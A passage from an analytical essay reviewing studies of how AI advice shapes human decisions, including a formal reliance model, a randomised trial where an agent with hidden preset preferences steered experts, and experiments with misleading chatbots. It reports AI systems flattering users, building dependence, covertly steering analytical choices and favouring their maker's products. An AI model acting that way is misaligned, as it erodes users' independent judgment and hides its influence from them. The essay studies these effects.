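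The model also leaves out loss of skill. Its baseline is how well the person could manage alone at the start, and it assumes that this ability never declines. Oberman acknowledges that it does decline with disuse, and that neither a cap nor a reset would restore it.

### Does reliance grow with use?

Most of the available evidence on the second equation measures attitudes. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people who used an AI assistant for coordination work rated their reliance on it at 4.90 out of 7 at first and 5.75 later. They said they became more comfortable as its behaviour became more predictable, but did not describe relying on it unconditionally. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and the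 share rises with experience. Growing trust is only one possible reason, since experienced users also set more ambitious tasks and the product improved.

A longer experiment fits the equation less well. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI over three weeks, or used no AI. People generally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and then persisted without growing. Oberman's equation can produce a plateau like this, but only if reliance fades at a noticeable rate, which weakens the reason to build reliance. However, the experiment measured whom people wanted to ask for advice, not whether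 they followed it.

In Oberman's model, the quality of the advice has no effect on how reliance grows. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) lends this some support. In its interviews and observations, people kept using chatbots that made consequential mistakes, because using them made people feel more capable. A forum post, *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, proposes instead that good advice increases reliance. It makes asking again sensible, so people practise less and become worse at noticing when the advice is wrong for them. The post's author is about 80% confident in this loop but puts only about 40% on it causing serious long-term disempowerment. Most delegation is harmless, and few people miss reading paper maps. But people discover that a map is bad when they end up in the wrong town, whereas a good assistant seldom fails visibly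 enough for them to learn to check its advice.

If the forum post is right, plain answers also build reliance, and the adviser needs no incentive. If each good answer has η = 0.005 and reliance never fades, ε passes one half after about 140 answers, even with a perfectly honest adviser. Shorter sessions would then not help unless people's habits were actually reset, but a cap would still work.

### What the person in the model cannot do

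The person in Oberman's model cannot choose to rely less on the adviser, because only the adviser's messages and the passage of time change ε. A real minister could cancel the contract, order her staff to work without AI for a month, or resolve to be more careful, and any of these would lower ε at once. The formal right to decide is largely a right to do such things. So the model shows what follows if people never use that right to break the habit, perhaps because they haven't noticed the habit or have no other way to get the work done. It does not prove that advice defeats the right itself.

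The person also ignores advice at random, so they are as likely to follow a recommendation to abolish the courts as a trivial one. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, an informed superior overrules exactly the proposals she dislikes. People probably check more carefully when the stakes are high, and if so, a single ε overstates the danger of dramatic bad advice. It may be about right for slightly bad advice that nobody would think to check. Oberman calls the single number a caricature because people trust an adviser more on some subjects than on others.

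The model assumes that a person who doesn't follow the advice also learns nothing from it. But a driver who hears "turn left" might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that somebody who draws such inferences can guarantee at least as much as somebody who doesn't, so his bound overstates their loss. At ε = 1 they are just as powerless, because they never get to act on what they infer. He leaves open whether their power falls steadily as ε rises to 1. Much of the use of advice in an office comes from such inferences, and an official who takes the facts from an AI's memo but rejects its conclusion may be better off for having it. But its figures may also anchor her judgment, which is another effect the model leaves out.

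Finally, the person's wants never change in the model. Oberman expects relationships with AI to change them, but leaves this to future work. This omission makes the model too optimistic, because a person who comes to prefer B to A would do B in every round, even when they ignore the advice, and would have no complaint.

### What the adviser is trained for

The adviser in the model maximises approval over a long relationship, but developers mostly don't train chatbots that way. *Who's in Charge?* notes that most data on users records their short-term preferences, which corresponds to a low γ. By Oberman's numbers, an adviser trained on such data would give plain answers.

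But the same study undermines another assumption that Oberman's threshold depends on, which is that messages that build reliance earn less approval at first. Claude users who gave feedback rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average. These users may be unusual, and disempowerment is not the same as reliance. But if messages that build reliance are popular immediately, c is zero or negative, and even an adviser that considers only the current answer has reason to send them, so a 15-round limit would achieve nothing. I think this is the weakest point in the case for resets.

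A more thorough remedy is to stop rewarding approval. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which Oberman co-wrote, proposes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Training would compare its estimates with a fixed body of data, never with what happened after people read them. Most of the text in that data would carry a label showing who claimed what, so the system would learn to explain what people say instead of imitating it. The paper proves that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is small, given assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are.

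A predictor like that would have no reason to make users rely on it, but its developers might. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require that the results of using one predictor not influence which predictors developers choose next. A company that replaced an honest predictor with one that kept more subscribers would break this condition.

Even an accurate predictor influences its readers. Suppose a bank will fail if people expect it to fail, and will survive otherwise. Either prediction would come true once published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that a system scored on accuracy could pick whichever self-fulfilling answer suited it, and proposes that the system report a set of answers instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a system that maximised its long-run accuracy could also benefit from making the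 world more predictable. Taking approval out of training removes Oberman's incentive, but it still matters what is rewarded instead.

### From one person to a society

Oberman states that his guarantee applies to one relationship, not to a whole system. Guarantees for many such relationships do not add up to a guarantee for a society, because the outcome depends on how people's decisions combine.

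Suppose all 200 members of a parliament would reject a bill without outside advice. An AI recommends passing it, and each member follows the recommendation with probability ε. The bill needs 101 votes to pass. If the members decide independently, it passes about 0.2% of the time at ε = 0.4 and more than 99% of the time at ε = 0.6. So a group can be much safer than any of its members while reliance is low, but much less safe once reliance passes one half. If all the members instead vote according to one party briefing, whose author follows the AI with probability ε, the chances are 40% and 60%, so a model of a society would have to include who listens to whom.

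It would also need a different account of what people do when they ignore the AI. Oberman can treat this as fixed for one person, but in a society, an official who ignores the AI may ask a colleague who got her opinion from it, or fall back on training that AI helped to write. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes this kind of feedback, in which AI shapes people's decisions, and the results shape both society and later AI systems. But it finds that existing studies do not yet establish that people widely adopt AI recommendations in important decisions with little checking. Most of these studies asked people what they would do or had done, rather than observing them.

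Oberman's model has only one adviser, but real advisers would have rivals. He compares building reliance to a firm that sells cheaply to attract customers who will later find it hard to leave. A competitor with better plain answers might win those customers back, or several firms might race to make users dependent first. We can't use his model to judge which is more likely. Companies and states, which Kulveit treats as agents in their own right, also take advice, and a single number poorly describes a ministry where one official asks the AI and another checks the result.

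The harm that caps and resets can't undo would probably matter more for a society than for one person. Laws, treaties and the abolition of departments last longer than the conversations that led to them, and each makes some later choices harder.

A society would also have to keep its safeguards independent of the advisers. Oberman's cap works because nothing in the conversation can loosen it. But he points out that the people who run an institution's cap use AI themselves. A regulator that asked an AI how much influence AI should have would let the adviser help set its own limit.

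## A randomised trial of experts whose AI agent had a preset preference

In Oberman's model, a person's loss of control depends on how often they follow an adviser whatever it recommends. Researchers can estimate this by choosing the recommendations at random. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) did this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each analysed data with an AI agent that favoured one of two defensible options at every important choice, and a secret coin flip decided which. On the analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time.

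The trial came from Anthropic and used its own agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes code and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The experts in the trial held all the formal authority and could reject anything the agent proposed.

### Five choices for a farming cooperative

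Participants acted as lead analyst for a fictional cooperative that subsidised an advice service for any member farm that wanted it. They had about an hour to estimate how much the service raised productivity and to recommend either extending it to every farm or discontinuing it. The board wanted an improvement of about 3–4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the trial by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

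The experts had to make four analytical choices to produce an estimate. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the options, and a Ukrainian news report, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, gives the share of participants who followed the agent on each choice.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
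| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare how the two groups of farms changed over time | Compare their levels, adjusting for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those enrolled | The whole membership | 81% |

Both options in each row are defensible, but they can lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose the farms that took the advice grew 6% more on the same land and spent 4% more to do it. Their yield per hectare would rise by 6%, well above the board's threshold, but their yield per unit of cost would rise by only 1.9% (1.06/1.04 ≈ 1.019), which falls short. An analyst who picks a measure in the first ten minutes may therefore decide the service's future without realising it.

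The researchers gave each agent hidden instructions on which option to favour for these four choices and for the final recommendation. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered, and change its position if the data clearly supported another option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed German account.

### The registered tests

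Researchers register their planned tests in advance so that they can't later pick whichever one came out best. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four tests, though only after 17 participants had started. This hardly matters for very large effects, but it is a reason for some caution about the smaller ones.

The main test pooled the four analytical choices. Participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. On average, the share choosing a given option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86 − 14). Without any influence from the agent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials (p < 0.001). In Oberman's terms, ε was about 0.72, meaning participants behaved as if they followed the agent regardless on 72%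 of choices and ignored it on the other 28%, matching it by chance on half of those (0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86). This value applies only to choices between two defensible options, so it can't be carried over to bad advice.

The agent also changed the minds of people who had already taken a side. They switched in 60% of cases when it argued for the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them, according to a Romanian report, Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The registered estimate of the difference is 53 points (p < 0.001). The 60% figure probably rests on about two dozen decisions, because the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of the 200 decisions. That leaves at most 46 in which the participant had already taken a side, and the coin would have put the agent on the participant's side in about half of those.

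The agent's stated preference had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of participants recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. The registered estimate, which also allowed for recommendations to postpone the decision, was 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069, against the usual threshold of 0.05). An Italian commentary, TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, notes that the test was one-tailed, so it looked for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.14. The same commentary reports that the result was significant without the adjustment for participants' characteristics (p = 0.037). By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with effects from −5 to +40 points, so the direct effect on the recommendation could be zero or quite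 large.

The remaining registered test, the closest to a test of rubber-stamping, examined whether the agent's preference made people more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it was also not significant (p = 0.110). If a larger trial confirmed it, this would be the most worrying of the four results, because those participants' own estimates would have given them a reason to disagree.

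### How the early choices shaped the recommendation

When participants wrote their recommendation, they already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so the agent had less room to persuade them. But the earlier choices had helped produce that estimate. In an exploratory analysis that they had not registered, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted people's recommendations using only the preferences the coin had assigned to the agent on the four analytical choices. Among participants who recommended either extending or discontinuing the service, 82% of these predictions were right. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

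The coin flips therefore predicted 21 more of every hundred recommendations than the simple guess did. This figure is exploratory and based on at most 50 people, so it could easily shrink in a new sample. But some effect of this kind is hard to avoid if the choices change the estimate and people compare the estimate with a threshold.

This affects where an institution should put its human check. If the cooperative's rules required a person to approve the final recommendation, the check would come at the stage where the agent's direct influence was weakest, after most of its indirect influence had taken effect. A minister who carefully compares a bill's projected cost with her budget is in the same position if an AI chose the projection method.

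### What participants said afterwards

Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately after the task, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and that people who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

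The 15% is easy to overinterpret, because an analyst who has to explain why she measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason for using that measure and may see no need to say who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. The 52% is also less damning than it looks, because the question was about the recommendation, where the agent's direct effect was smallest.

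Obozrevatel reports that the agent influenced participants who felt the recommendation was their own about as much as those who gave the agent more of the credit. A person's sense of ownership was therefore a poor guide to how much the agent had influenced them. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture. Reading their reports would not help much either, because the written justifications gave competent reasons and, for 85% of the analysts, did not mention the agent.

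Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家, though a group of 50 would reveal only a large difference. Knowing more about AI may not help people judge their own performance either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT, and those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

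### Influence without error

Most research on over-reliance uses questions with a right answer, so that experimenters can count how often people accept wrong advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which advisers with a hidden aim steered people towards worse options. Herdağdelen and colleagues instead gave the agent only defensible positions, so there was no mistake to count. KIberblick notes that a review looking only for errors would miss this kind of influence. A second analyst could check every line of code and every figure and rightly approve the work.

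TecnoAndroid objects that accepting a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual independence. That is a fair defence of any single participant, who may have reasoned well about what they heard. But chance determined which option the agent favoured, and most participants would have accepted an equally honest argument for the other one. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it, and on 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

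For one cooperative choosing between two acceptable measures, this does little harm. Across the trial, the coin flips also pushed people in both directions, but the preferences of a widely used agent need not balance out like this. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose a hundred research teams would split evenly between two measures if they worked alone. If they all used an agent that preferred yield per hectare, and followed it as often as the participants did, 86 of them would use that measure. Readers would see broad agreement among teams that appeared to be independent. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

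The shared preference could also serve somebody's interests. *Gradual disempowerment* arguments usually concern unintended drift, but *The Quiet Bundling* gives a commercial example. Coding agents that had to write a program using an AI service overwhelmingly chose their own maker's software kit over a competitor's. The same agents showed no meaningful favouritism when grading code labelled as their own company's. A customer would get a working program and have no reason to complain, and the agent's maker would gain a sale.

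Some evidence suggests that an agent's opinions do not always affect results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) gave agents a question that 71 human teams had already studied: whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Instructions to take an anti-immigration view barely changed the agents' estimates, whereas the human teams' estimates varied with their own views in the expected direction. Letting an agent make analytical choices could therefore sometimes remove a human bias, but people would still need a way to notice any bias the agent had.

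Clearer instructions can limit an agent's discretion. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), researchers gave a model the same medical evidence with different descriptions. The model found harm 88 percentage points more often when the description made harm seem plausible. The gap fell to 72 points and then to 54 as the instructions indicated the intended analysis more clearly. But clearer instructions only help users who already know which analysis they want, and many participants in the trial apparently had no view until the agent offered one.

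Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's opinion before giving their own. KIberblick similarly advises people to write down which way they lean before consulting the agent. The trial only modestly supports stating a view first. Participants who had already taken a side kept to it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, whereas people overall departed from the agent's preference on 14% of choices. Stating a view may have helped, but those who did so may simply have been surer of themselves, and most of them still switched. The agent influenced people by arguing for one side, so presenting the best argument for each option addresses that influence more directly.

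### Whether people would behave this way at work

The data were synthetic, so no real farm depended on the outcome. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An economist with twenty years' experience of farm subsidies, who would have to defend the result to angry farmers, might well start with a preferred measure and refuse to give it up. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their effect, so an ordinary agent may have less influence.

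Professionals don't always find AI persuasive. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) describes an experiment in which 372 Danish family doctors assessed the risk of a urinary tract infection and were persuaded less by an AI diagnosis than by an equally informative rapid test. These doctors were working in their own field, on a question of fact, with a familiar test for comparison, while the analysts had none of those advantages. According to The Transmitter, nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts over time.

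The trial's most serious limitation as a test of whether advice alone is enough is that the agent also wrote the code and ran the analysis. Participants may have accepted its preference because its argument convinced them, or because the work was already going that way and they didn't want to interrupt it. The 77% who repeated its arguments had at least taken them in, but this doesn't show that the arguments caused their choices. A trial could separate these explanations by having some agents only talk while people wrote the code, and others write code without arguing for anything.

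Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one, and six of the 11 made serious errors, compared with three of the 50. The 11 were less experienced on average, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the agent. But if the agent caused even part of it, employers will have a good reason to keep such agents despite their influence on analysts.

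The trial also did not measure whether people would resist advice they had good reason to oppose. The agent had instructions to back down when the data clearly contradicted it. Participants may have gone along with it on 86% of choices because they thought it mattered little which option they chose. They might have refused if the agent had proposed leaving out every farm where the service had failed.

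## Ordinary users and misleading advice

The agent in Anthropic's trial recommended only defensible options for the four analytical choices, so the trial could not show whether people reject plainly wrong advice. Several experiments in 2026 tested this by giving ordinary people wrong answers from an AI, or from a text labeled as AI, and leaving them free to ignore the answers.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

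Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pen cost 11 dollars together, the notebook costs 10 dollars more than the pen, and the question is how much the pen costs. Many people answer 1 dollar, but the right answer is 50 cents. Of the participants, 238 could consult a chatbot within the questionnaire, and the other 121 worked alone. On each puzzle, the chatbot was set at random to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. It sounded confident and added a short explanation in both cases.

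People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without any help. Scores are a better measure of that influence. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so wrong advice led people to miss about three in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right.

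These scores also give a rough value for Oberman's ε, the probability that a person follows a message whatever it recommends. People who always follow the chatbot solve every puzzle it gets right and none it gets wrong, while its accuracy doesn't affect the scores of people who ignore it. The difference between the two scores, 0.71 − 0.315, therefore puts ε at about 0.4 over all the puzzles. If we count only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, ε is about 0.74, close to the 0.72 for the analysts. Both puzzle figures are probably a little high, since some people must have recognised correct explanations.

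Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%. Some of the increase was justified, because their average score rose by about 5 points. But people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often, as did people who enjoyed effortful thinking less. In a second experiment with 485 people, about a third used the chatbot once or never. They scored about the same as the other participants on a short intelligence test, so intelligence alone doesn't explain why they avoided it. Among people who consulted the chatbot, trust in AI was also the most consistent predictor of accepting a wrong answer. These are correlations, and trust may partly reflect good experiences with reliable chatbots.

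Wharton Executive Education (2026), which trains managers at the business school where Shaw and Nave work, presents their findings as important for anyone managing people. That claim has a narrow basis, because participants solved seven trick puzzles in one sitting. They had no colleagues to ask, and their answers had no lasting consequences for them.

### Money, feedback and time

People might check advice more carefully if they have something to lose from mistakes. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered half of 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also accepted correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good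 advice from bad rather than more suspicious of everything the chatbot told them.

Even so, they followed wrong advice more than half the time, although the feedback repeatedly showed them the chatbot's mistakes. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. That matters for the minister, who has plenty at stake but doesn't find out within seconds whether a bill was a good idea.

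With a 30-second limit on each puzzle, people did not accept wrong answers more often (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit), but they were worse at replacing them. In pooled data from the three experiments, people who received a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one 37.1% of the time with money and feedback, but only 6.2% of the time under time pressure. The ability to override an adviser is therefore of limited use to people who have no time to work out a better answer.

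### Losing "I don't know"

The uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model can defend herself by withholding approval. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still use the equivalent defence, declining to answer, when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and always let them decline to answer.

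The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would get them wrong. The questions were about details that seldom appear in writing, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always invented an answer. Three more advanced models all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore measure how people react to bad advice, not how often AI gives it.

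In the first experiment, access to the AI reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 36% to 6%. The live model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time the share fell from 44% to 3%. In the later experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it.

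| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Advice on request | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
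| Advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Without money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three experiments, so people lost about two thirds of the answers they would have got right. They must have replaced some of their own correct answers with the AI's. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

Financial stakes reduced the damage to accuracy. People who could choose asked the AI less often, and those shown its answers without asking followed them less. But stakes hardly changed the large gap in "I don't know" answers between people with and without AI. Where stakes made people more cautious, they did so by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that caution would increase mainly without it.

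In the experiment with reminders, people with AI were right on 16% of questions, declined to answer 8% and were wrong on the other 76%. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about half a cent, largely because they declined so often.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that. Chatbots answer most questions about films correctly, and nobody told the participants that these questions were unusual or gave them feedback. Accepting the answers could therefore have been reasonable, even though the tool turned out to be unreliable. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right and giving an answer would normally serve them better.

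When an AI's drafts have a good record, it is sensible for the minister to approve them routinely, but she will then also approve the few that will harm her. The film questions suggest that an unrequested draft could have this effect as easily as one she had asked for.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's may help protect them, though the trial with the analysts supported this only modestly. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, studied 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. A third worked without AI as a comparison group, and the rest were randomly assigned to give their first answer either before or after seeing the AI's.

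Each of the 12 tasks described a classroom situation, and trainees had to give a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one, a pupil rarely speaks in class but takes notes and completes the work. A panel of experts had judged silence alone to be weak evidence of low engagement. The misleading recommendation was to treat the pupil as disengaged and call on pupils at random. Half the recommendations each trainee saw were misleading, and half matched the experts' answer.

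| | Judged first, then saw the AI's advice | Saw the AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first protected the trainees from misleading advice. When given such advice, those who judged first did about as well as the trainees without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. Calculated as for the puzzles, ε is about 0.12 for those who judged first and 0.29 for those who saw the advice first.

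Judging first could also make people resist good advice. Yan found no significant harm of this kind, but the estimate is imprecise. Taking the percentages at face value, judging first gains 16 points when the advice is bad and loses 1 when it is good, so it helps overall if more than about 6% of the advice is bad. If the true loss were about 12 points, which the data do not rule out, more than 40% of the advice would have to be bad for judging first to help overall.

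The results also call for caution because Yan did not register the analysis in advance, the trainees came from one university, and the same experts approved both the answers and the misleading texts. The procedure changed more than the order, since writing down an answer makes people think about the question and gives them a position to defend.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes a study in which people judged faces on their own and saw the AI's opinion only if it contradicted theirs. They followed it less than people who received advice in the ordinary way. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, but also 41% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the two groups.

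When people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, they create the record of unaided decisions needed to detect bias in that advice. These scores don't measure that benefit.

### The weight of AI and human advice

Advice still influences people who have already made their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate, and then answered again. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate (a mean weight of advice of 0.51). They moved towards it whether it would have improved their own estimate or made it worse, and they gave it more weight under time pressure.

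Human advisers also pull people's answers towards their own, so the figure for AI should be compared with one for humans. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) makes this comparison in a forecasting task and finds that people give similar weight to both kinds of advice. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, measured anchoring without first asking people for their own estimates. They asked 273 people, most of them recruited through sports clubs and teams, how likely teams were to win matches at the 2024 Olympics. For most matches, the researchers showed a probability that they attributed to "an expert" or "an AI" but had set themselves, somewhat too high or too low.

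The high and low figures differed by about 15 points, and this difference changed people's answers by 4.75 points, roughly a third as much. The effect was about 5.4 points with the AI label and 4.1 with the expert label. Dividing these effects by 15 makes them comparable to the weights from the other studies.

| Task | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*) | 0.41 | 0.44 |
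| Olympic matches (Wunderlich and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Pathology (*Stuck on Suggestions*) | 0.51 | not tested |
| Dates of historical events (Yaniv) | not tested | 0.27 |

Only the first two rows compare AI and human advisers on the same task. The difference in the Olympic study was not statistically significant, and participants in the forecasting study gave slightly more weight to the human expert. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review in which the usual weight of other people's advice was about a third. The AI advisers in these studies therefore had ordinary to moderate influence, with weights far below 1.

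Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between this result and the finding that people adopted four out of five wrong answers from a chatbot. A forecaster already has a number and can move it partway toward the advice, but someone stuck on a puzzle either takes the chatbot's answer or doesn't. People solving the puzzles also chose when to open the chat, and presumably did so more often when they were stuck. Governments make both kinds of decision. A finance minister can settle on a growth forecast between her own and the AI's, but a draft law on inheritance is usually too complicated for that kind of compromise.

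On longer tasks, some people adopt nearly all of an AI's advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), a quarter of the plans that people submitted after seeing AI advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of plans by people who had not seen it. In an experiment that assigned the advice at random, people who saw it also became more confident in themselves.

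Adding a rival AI adviser may do little to return influence to the person being advised. In the forecasting study, people who saw one AI, a company's system, gave it a pooled weight of 0.65 and their own first forecast 0.35. When they also saw a second AI of their own, the two AIs together received almost exactly the same weight as the single AI had, split 0.37 and 0.28, and the first forecast still received 0.35. The estimate for a single AI is imprecise, but if the pattern holds, a parliament that hired a second AI adviser would reduce the first one's influence without relying any more on its own judgement.

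### Distrust and under-use

Researchers have also long found evidence that people reject algorithms they ought to use. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 study in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, a pattern psychologists call algorithm aversion, but also a 2019 study in which people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) calls the evidence mixed, but notes that recent studies increasingly find that people use advice to the same degree whether it comes from a person or a machine.

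Wunderlich and colleagues discuss one proposed explanation, that people favour an algorithm only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personalised advice. People would then trust an algorithm's revenue forecast but distrust its advice about a marriage. Many people do ask chatbots about their relationships, however, which does not fit this prediction neatly.

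People's reports of how much they trust advice are a poor guide to their behaviour, and can overstate or understate its influence. In the Olympic study, 51% of participants said that neither the AI nor the expert had helped them, but their answers still moved by 2.7 points, or about a sixth of the gap. More people named the expert as helpful than the AI, although the AI label had at least as much influence and made people more confident. A minister who sincerely says that she ignores the AI's figures may still be influenced by them.

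*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), by contrast, found that people rated an AI adviser as more reliable and less annoying than a human one, but neither adviser changed what they did when money depended on it or made them significantly more confident than people without advice. This is the clearest evidence here against assuming that people do what a well-liked chatbot recommends. It also fits the finding that people consulted the puzzle chatbot only about half the time. Even if people who ask for advice usually follow it, the advice can still have only modest influence overall, at least while asking remains optional.

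### Misleading advice in real conversations

In all these experiments, researchers chose both the questions and the wrong answers people were given. *Who's in Charge?* instead looks at what people brought to Claude themselves, in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It illustrates situational disempowerment, the harm to a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions described earlier, with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She might come to believe, wrongly, that the forest is scrubland. She might accept under pressure that jobs matter more than wildlife, which is not her own view. Or she might be short of time and submit an AI-written comment that does not express what she thinks.

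This list does not include taking advice, or losing a skill by itself. A patient who follows a doctor's instructions defers to the doctor, but if the doctor is right and the patient wants to get well, the outcome is what the patient would have wanted. Similarly, few people can navigate by the stars, but with satellite navigation they still get where they want to go. The distinction is sensible for judging a single conversation, but it leaves out the dependence that good advice can slowly create.

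Another AI model rated each conversation for the potential for such harm, because a user's real values are seldom clear from a transcript. The most common severe rating was for potentially distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. Clear signs of actual harm were rarer, at 0.048% for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

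Chatbots most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user. People arrived with a suspicion about a partner or a conspiracy, asked whether they were right, and built on the chatbot's confirmation. In the experiments, by contrast, wrong advice drew people away from their own answers. Weight of advice cannot measure the effect of agreement, because its formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate. Forming a judgment before seeing the advice would not help these users much, since they had already made up their minds.

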